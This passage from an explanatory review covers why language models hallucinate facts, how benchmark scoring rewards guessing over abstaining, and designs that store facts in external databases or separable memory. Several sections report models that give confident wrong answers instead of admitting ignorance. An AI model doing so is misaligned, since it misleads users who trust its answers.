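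Losing familiarity also causes problems. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that most models decline in similar ways whether a concept is rare or doesn't exist, and quite differently when it is common. A model may say that it lacks the information, suggest that the user made a typing error, or say that the thing has no date associated with it. Only the first is safe if the user has asked about something real but obscure. For example, a model that has forgotten a chemist's name might falsely say that the chemist has no recorded birthday.

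*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that if developers use familiarity to decide when a model should decline to answer, the model will decline more often on questions about obscure entities, including some it could have answered. The same study found that changing a model's internal signals can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

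Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* that false answers have two causes. They gave three older models up to about 50,000 sentences each to complete with a fact, then looked at what the feed-forward layers had retrieved by the end of the subject's name. When a model answered wrongly, they blamed missing knowledge if the right answer was not among the top 1% of possible tokens in any layer. Otherwise, they blamed a failure to select the right answer, which they traced to attention in the upper layers.

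| Model | Right answers | Errors from missing knowledge | Errors from failed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J 6B | 27% | 67% | 33% |

When the model lacked the knowledge, the subject tended to be obscure and the answer was often nonsense. For example, one answer was that a band called Mountain City Four "was formed in December". When selection failed, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

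The 1% cutoff is generous. For Llama-2 it covers the top 320 tokens, and a common country could rank that high even if the model had no information about the person, so some of the "failed selection" errors were probably cases of missing knowledge. The method also took each model's top word as its answer, so the models couldn't abstain.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* studied the question in recent models. It tests whether a fact is stored by giving the model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asking for the answer. Suppose the fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To show that it can recall this without the article, a model has to say where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, with each question asked in two wordings.

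By this standard, failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for a larger share in stronger models. Larger models improved mainly by storing more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion, and more of the remaining errors were failures of recall.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests with the article's text, but as recalled only if the model passes all four tests without the text. A model that can name the venue where Oasis first played, but not the band that first played at the Boardwalk, therefore counts as failing to recall the fact. On multiple-choice tests, questions in the reverse direction, such as from venue to band, were no harder than questions in the original direction, so the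 model had stored the connection.

Tests of reasoning give better evidence that the facts are stored. When reasoning models were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored, and reasoning added 20 percentage points. It directly recalled 85% of the popular facts it had stored, and reasoning added 11 points.

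A model that immediately says "I don't know" may therefore miss an answer it could have found by reasoning. But if it tries to reason its way to a fact it never stored, it may invent one. To choose well, it needs some indication of whether reasoning can reach the answer. The study doesn't show how well models judge this, because it used only short-answer prompts and excluded the few refusals from its scores.

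A model can also give a false answer when it can recall the right one. *HACK* (2025) first identifies questions that a model can answer correctly, then changes the prompt to induce errors. One altered prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, revising for a general knowledge test, which may hint that mistakes are acceptable. These errors can occur without forgetting, so a study of forgetting has to measure how often the model made them before it forgot anything.

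### Why tests reward guessing

Even a model with good information about which questions it can answer correctly may guess if its training rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They compare two models with the same stored information, one that declines to answer whenever it is unsure and one that guesses instead. The guessing model gets the higher score, so a developer who trains models to do well on such tests will end up with something more like it.

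One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns it on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is right 80% of the time gains 0.2 points per answer on average, and one that is right 70% of the time loses 0.2. The threshold $t$ sets how sure a model should be before it answers.

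Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 out of 100 questions. The cautious one declines to answer the rest, while the other guesses and gets 5 of them right.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 50 | −80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50 | −350 |

This scoring works only if the model can estimate $p$. A model that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right half the time will still answer at a threshold of 0.75, and will lose one point per answer on average. The penalty rewards the model for using the information it has about its own knowledge. If forgetting has damaged that information, a penalty at test time won't restore it, though further training might.

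Actual tests use different thresholds. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, calculates a net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on a revised set of short factual questions, reports only the share of right answers, so its threshold is 0. Since August 2026, Epoch has also included an instruction that discourages models from abstaining. Discouraging abstention makes sense for measuring how much a model has stored, because a model that declines might still know the answer, but it would be a poor target for training.

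Google's official score for the same questions is in between. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the right answers among all questions and the right answers among attempted ones. This works out at

$$F = \frac{2C}{1 + A}$$

where $C$ is the share of all questions that the model gets right and $A$ is the share that it attempts. A guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than $F/2$. The cautious model above would score 67%, so it would gain from any guess with a better than one-in-three chance.

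### Do models that know more invent less?

If abstaining depends on stored knowledge, the hallucination rate might fall as models learn more. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists 2025 results for seven OpenAI models that couldn't search the web. It gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. The last column converts that share to the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses.

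| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 35% |

Among the first five, the models that know more make fewer false statements only because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge. When they don't know an answer, they nearly always give a wrong one. The two models that know least have by far the lowest rates of wrong answers. Although o4-mini knows about as much as gpt-5-thinking-mini, its rate is three times as high, so the difference isn't due to a lack of knowledge and probably comes from training.

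In Google's models, too, the hallucination rate has varied independently of knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate of 88%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then gave fewer wrong answers without getting more right. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3 Pro with 56% right answers and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% and 33. Subtracting each net score from the percentage of right answers gives about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions for the older model and 22 for the newer one.

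In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore gives about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, or around 69% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has lower accuracy but a far lower hallucination rate. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights.

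Abstaining may even be easier for a model that has learned very little. In OpenAI's example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in that language, while one that has learned some must estimate whether its answer is right. The familiarity account also suggests this, because as a model learns more, a larger share of the questions it still gets wrong should be about familiar names.

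These comparisons are also flawed because each model's hallucination rate is measured on a different set of questions. The questions Fable can't answer are probably harder than most of those a small model can't answer, and they may lead to more plausible guesses. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that none of the models can answer.

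## Are answers more reliable when facts are kept outside the weights?

A model that answers from its weights has an unreliable signal of whether it has stored a fact. A database gives a clearer signal, because a search for a chemist's birthday either finds an entry or doesn't. A network could therefore keep skills such as grammar and reasoning in its weights and look up most facts.

Karpathy argues for his "cognitive core" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks training on internet text fills a network with knowledge and, separately, teaches it to solve problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back because they rely on it too much. People are bad at memorising, he says, so they have to look for patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice. He predicts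 that in 20 years a model with only a billion weights could hold a productive conversation, and that it would be one that "knows that it doesn't know" a fact and might have to look it up.

Karpathy offers no experiments to support these intuitions. He also concedes part of the main objection, that a model needs knowledge to use a source well. He says a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, so models should keep a basic curriculum and lose only esoteric facts.

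Even writing a query takes some knowledge. If a user asks when the discoverer of radium was born, the model has to know who that was, or know to look it up first. Judging a source takes knowledge too. Suppose a web page gives 1990 as the birth year of a chemist who worked with Marie Curie. A model can notice the mistake only if it has a rough idea of when Curie lived.

### Training a model to look facts up

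In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a database from the start of training. They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of passages, then trained a smaller model to do the same for about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. This gave them a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and 15 August 1769.

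They also inserted a lookup into the training text before each of these facts. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the lookup consists of a query (Napoleon, birth date) and the value from the database, and the sentence then continues with the date. The date therefore appears twice, and the training loss ignores it the first time:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and 1 for nearly all others. The loss trains the model to write the query and to repeat the date in the sentence. When the model has to repeat the date, it can copy it from the lookup, so training does little to make it memorise the date.

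When the finished model writes a query, software searches for the most similar entry and inserts its value into the text. The wording doesn't have to match exactly, so a query for Napoleon's "birthday" can find his "birth date". If no entry has a similarity of at least 0.6, the software can return "unknown".

The table compares two models with 382 million weights, trained on the same Wikipedia text, with the much larger Llama-2 7B:

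| Test | Ordinary model | Limited memory model | Same model, database off | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims in biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Factual statements completed correctly | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% | 60.5% |
| Right answers about obscure subjects | 22.7% | 50.8% | – | 29.2% |

The database helped most with obscure subjects, where the small model easily beat one about 18 times its size. Perplexity on new text fell from 7.7 to 6.3, even though the model had to write its own queries. Scores on general language tests hardly changed. Training took 1.8 times as long, and generating each token took 2.2 times as long.

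Zhao and colleagues also tried moving only some of the facts to the database, starting with those that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn. In a model with 176 million weights, moving half of the facts raised the share of supported claims from 10.1% to 26.1%, and moving all of them raised it to 30.6%. Most of the benefit came from the harder half, which the researchers describe as typically long-tail or very specific facts.

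About two thirds of the claims in the biographies still had no support. In one example, the ordinary model described the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura as a pop album. The limited memory model looked up his position and birth date, but made no lookup before inventing the claim that he had played baseball as a child. It then queried the database for the manager who had made him a regular player, received the irrelevant value "Japan national team", ignored it and wrote "Shinji Ono".

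The weights still contain some facts. With the database off, the model completed 38.5% of the factual statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of these statements are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and the marking process probably missed some facts. The biography results are less consistent. Without the database, two of the four limited memory models had a higher share of supported claims than the matching ordinary model, and two had a lower share.

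### Deleting a fact by deleting its entry

A developer can make such a model forget a fact by removing an entry from the database, without further training. Zhao and colleagues tested this on data about 200 invented authors by deleting the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never trained on that material, and the model's score on everything else stayed the same. NPO, the unlearning method based on training, also passed the statistical test but lowered the score on other material from 0.60 to 0.45.

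Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked what happens to individual facts. They used the model with 382 million weights and ran 12,228 tests in which they deleted a fact, including versions of it under other names, and then asked for it. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. With the database on, the result depended on which other entries remained:

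| Database | Deleted facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia database | 0.7% |
| Small database of plain facts | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Added entries with the same subject but a different answer | 7.2% |
| Added entries that lead to the same answer in other words | 13.6% |

For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the "seat of government" remained, and the model still answered "Washington, D.C."

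The 13.6% is an average across databases with widely varying results. On the database about countries, the model still answered 46% of direct questions correctly after the deletion, down from about 63%. On the one about politicians, it got almost nothing right even before the deletion, which lowered the average.

The 0.11% is also weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because the same model completed 38.5% of factual statements without a database in Zhao and colleagues' test. One likely reason for the difference is that Raeesi and Roed adjusted the model's output to make lookups more likely. With the database off, a lookup returned "unknown", which may have kept the model from producing an answer stored in its weights. Raeesi and Roed's test therefore shows that the model rarely outputs deleted facts in this set-up, but its weights may contain them.

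### When the lookup finds nothing

In another of Raeesi and Roed's examples, they deleted the entry for the US capital but not the one for the largest US city, and the model then named New York City as the capital.

Their settings made this kind of mistake more likely, because the software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. On the original database, the model answered about 46% of questions correctly before the deletion and about 1% afterwards. The researchers didn't count false answers and abstentions separately among the other replies after the deletion, but most were probably false, since a lookup always returned some value.

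It is safer for a failed lookup to return "unknown", but Zhao and colleagues never trained their models to respond to that result. In their biography test, the model kept writing after the word. They leave it to future work to train models to check, reason and try again after a failed lookup.

Such training might be easier than teaching an ordinary model to abstain, because software can detect a failed lookup without estimating what the weights contain. But the software will miss facts worded differently in the database if the similarity threshold is too high, and return facts about something else if it is too low. A database has room to store every name exactly, so it avoids the memory limit that Guo and Li derived for weights, but approximate matching can still cause similar false alarms.

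### Memory that developers can remove from the network

Some designs keep memorised material in the network but separate it from the rest. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried letting repeated texts change only one group of feed-forward neurons, the memory neurons, while all other texts changed only the remaining, general neurons. The general neurons learned less because they were not trained on the repeated texts. They also came to depend on the memory neurons, which were active throughout training, so removing the memory neurons damaged the model.

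Their solution was to let every document train a shared set of neurons and to add a pool of "sink" neurons. Each document switches on its own fixed selection of sinks, so a repeated document trains the same ones every time, while most other documents don't train any given sink. Patterns common to many documents build up in the shared neurons. Details of a single document tend to be overwritten there but survive in its sinks, which the developer removes after training.

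In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. The models still predicted new text about as well as ordinarily trained models. But some of the memorised text remained in the shared neurons. The method also depends on recognising copies of the same document. In a smaller experiment, it still worked when 10% of the repeated documents had the wrong label, but much less well at 50%.

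Ghosal and colleagues tested only verbatim memorisation, so it isn't clear what happens to facts. A fact that appears in many different documents would presumably end up in the shared neurons, and one that appears in a single document might be lost when the sinks are removed. They didn't test whether a model that has lost a fact abstains or invents an answer.

### Separate memory for rare facts

Other designs also use a separate memory to protect rare facts. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 groups, then kept splitting each group into 16 until they had 65,536 groups at the fourth level. Each group can have its own block of weights. When the model processes a text, it loads only the blocks for that text's topic, and training changes only those blocks and a small anchor model that processes every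 text.

This directly addresses overwriting, because training on text about football can't change the block for rare metals. The researchers tested it by asking for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. Of the roughly 24 elements that the training text mentions least, a model with 1.4 billion weights got about 4 right (17%). Adding memory equal to about a tenth of the model's size raised this to about 20 (83%). On a wider set of knowledge tests, the gain for a model with 410 million weights was much smaller, from 40.9% to 45.9%.

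Unlike database entries, these blocks consist of ordinary weights, so a developer can remove a whole topic but can't read or correct a single entry. The model also gets no signal that a fact is missing, so it could still invent answers to questions its memory doesn't cover.

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a large table that the model consults for short sequences of tokens, such as names and stock phrases. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. The last few tokens determine which table entries the model retrieves, and a gate decides how much they count:

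$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the model's signal for the text so far and $k$ is a signal computed from the retrieved entries, both rescaled to a standard size, and $d$ is the length of each. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the entries don't fit the text, $\alpha$ should be close to 0, so they have little effect on the model.

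The researchers compared two models that each have 27 billion weights and need the same amount of computation. One has some of its weights in the table, and the other has no table. The table raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by 3.4 points and the score on a set of reasoning tasks by 5.0. They attribute the gain in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to piece together familiar names and phrases. In smaller models, results were best when the table had 20–25% of the weights that are inactive for any one token. Giving it much more made predictions worse, because a table can't replace computation.

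This gives Karpathy's view some support, since storing static knowledge separately seems to help reasoning. But Engram gives the model a better place to store knowledge without reducing how much it has. According to *EngramEdit* (2026), switching off Engram's table severely reduces factual knowledge but largely spares reasoning about text in the prompt, much as open-book skill survived Merullo and colleagues' weight edit. The paper also presents a way to update facts by changing only the table. This is harder than changing a database entry because the table is organised by sequences of tokens, not by facts. *NGM* (2026) lists several related designs, including the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses a similar table and gate.

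### When stored facts and supplied text disagree

Supplying the right text doesn't guarantee that a model will stick to it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an ordinary model with a billion weights received passages about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan and had to write his biography. It copied his date of birth correctly, then added that he was born in Busan, which the passages didn't mention.

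Making a model more accurate when it answers without a source can make this problem worse. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that adjust a model's internal signals or its scores for the next token to help it express what it has stored. The strongest, TruthX, raised Llama-2 7B Chat's score on a test of common misconceptions from 54.6% to 73.9%.

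They then gave the models text that contradicted their stored knowledge. One prompt stated that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the US is German. The question was which language is official in the country of the creator's spouse, and the correct answer according to the text was German. The unmodified model gave answers that followed from the text in 82.5% of cases, but only in 26.5% with TruthX. This relative drop of 67.9% is the largest in the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives the maximum as 69.7%. The other three methods tested on this model lowered the score to between 60.5% and 65.7%.

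Some of the drop could come from damage to multi-step reasoning. But Bi and colleagues also found that the methods raised the models' scores for the stored answers and lowered them for the supplied ones, which suggests the models were relying more on memory.

The effect of this on reliability depends on whether the text is true. If a user supplies a current document and the model answers with an outdated fact from its weights, the answer will be wrong. But the supplied statements in this test were deliberately false, so the unmodified model's 82.5% also shows how readily it bases answers on false text. A web search that returns a page with a wrong birthday could lead to a wrong answer in the same way.

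A model with fewer stored facts is less likely to override the text it is given, whether that text is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues replaced facts in the database with false ones and asked similar multi-step questions. After some training on the format, their small model gave the answer that followed from the changed entries 69.6% of the time. This is useful when a developer corrects an entry, but it also means that an error in the database can end up in the answers.

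An invented example shows when stored knowledge is worth keeping. Suppose that a source is right 95% of the time, that a model's memory is right 60% of the time about rare facts and 99% of the time about common ones, and that their errors are independent. When only one of them is right about a rare fact, it is the source about 93% of the time. For a common fact, it is the model's memory about 84% of the time. The model could therefore forget most rare facts with little loss of reliability, provided that it looks them up and abstains when it finds nothing. If it also forgot the common ones, it would lose its best way to detect a source's errors.
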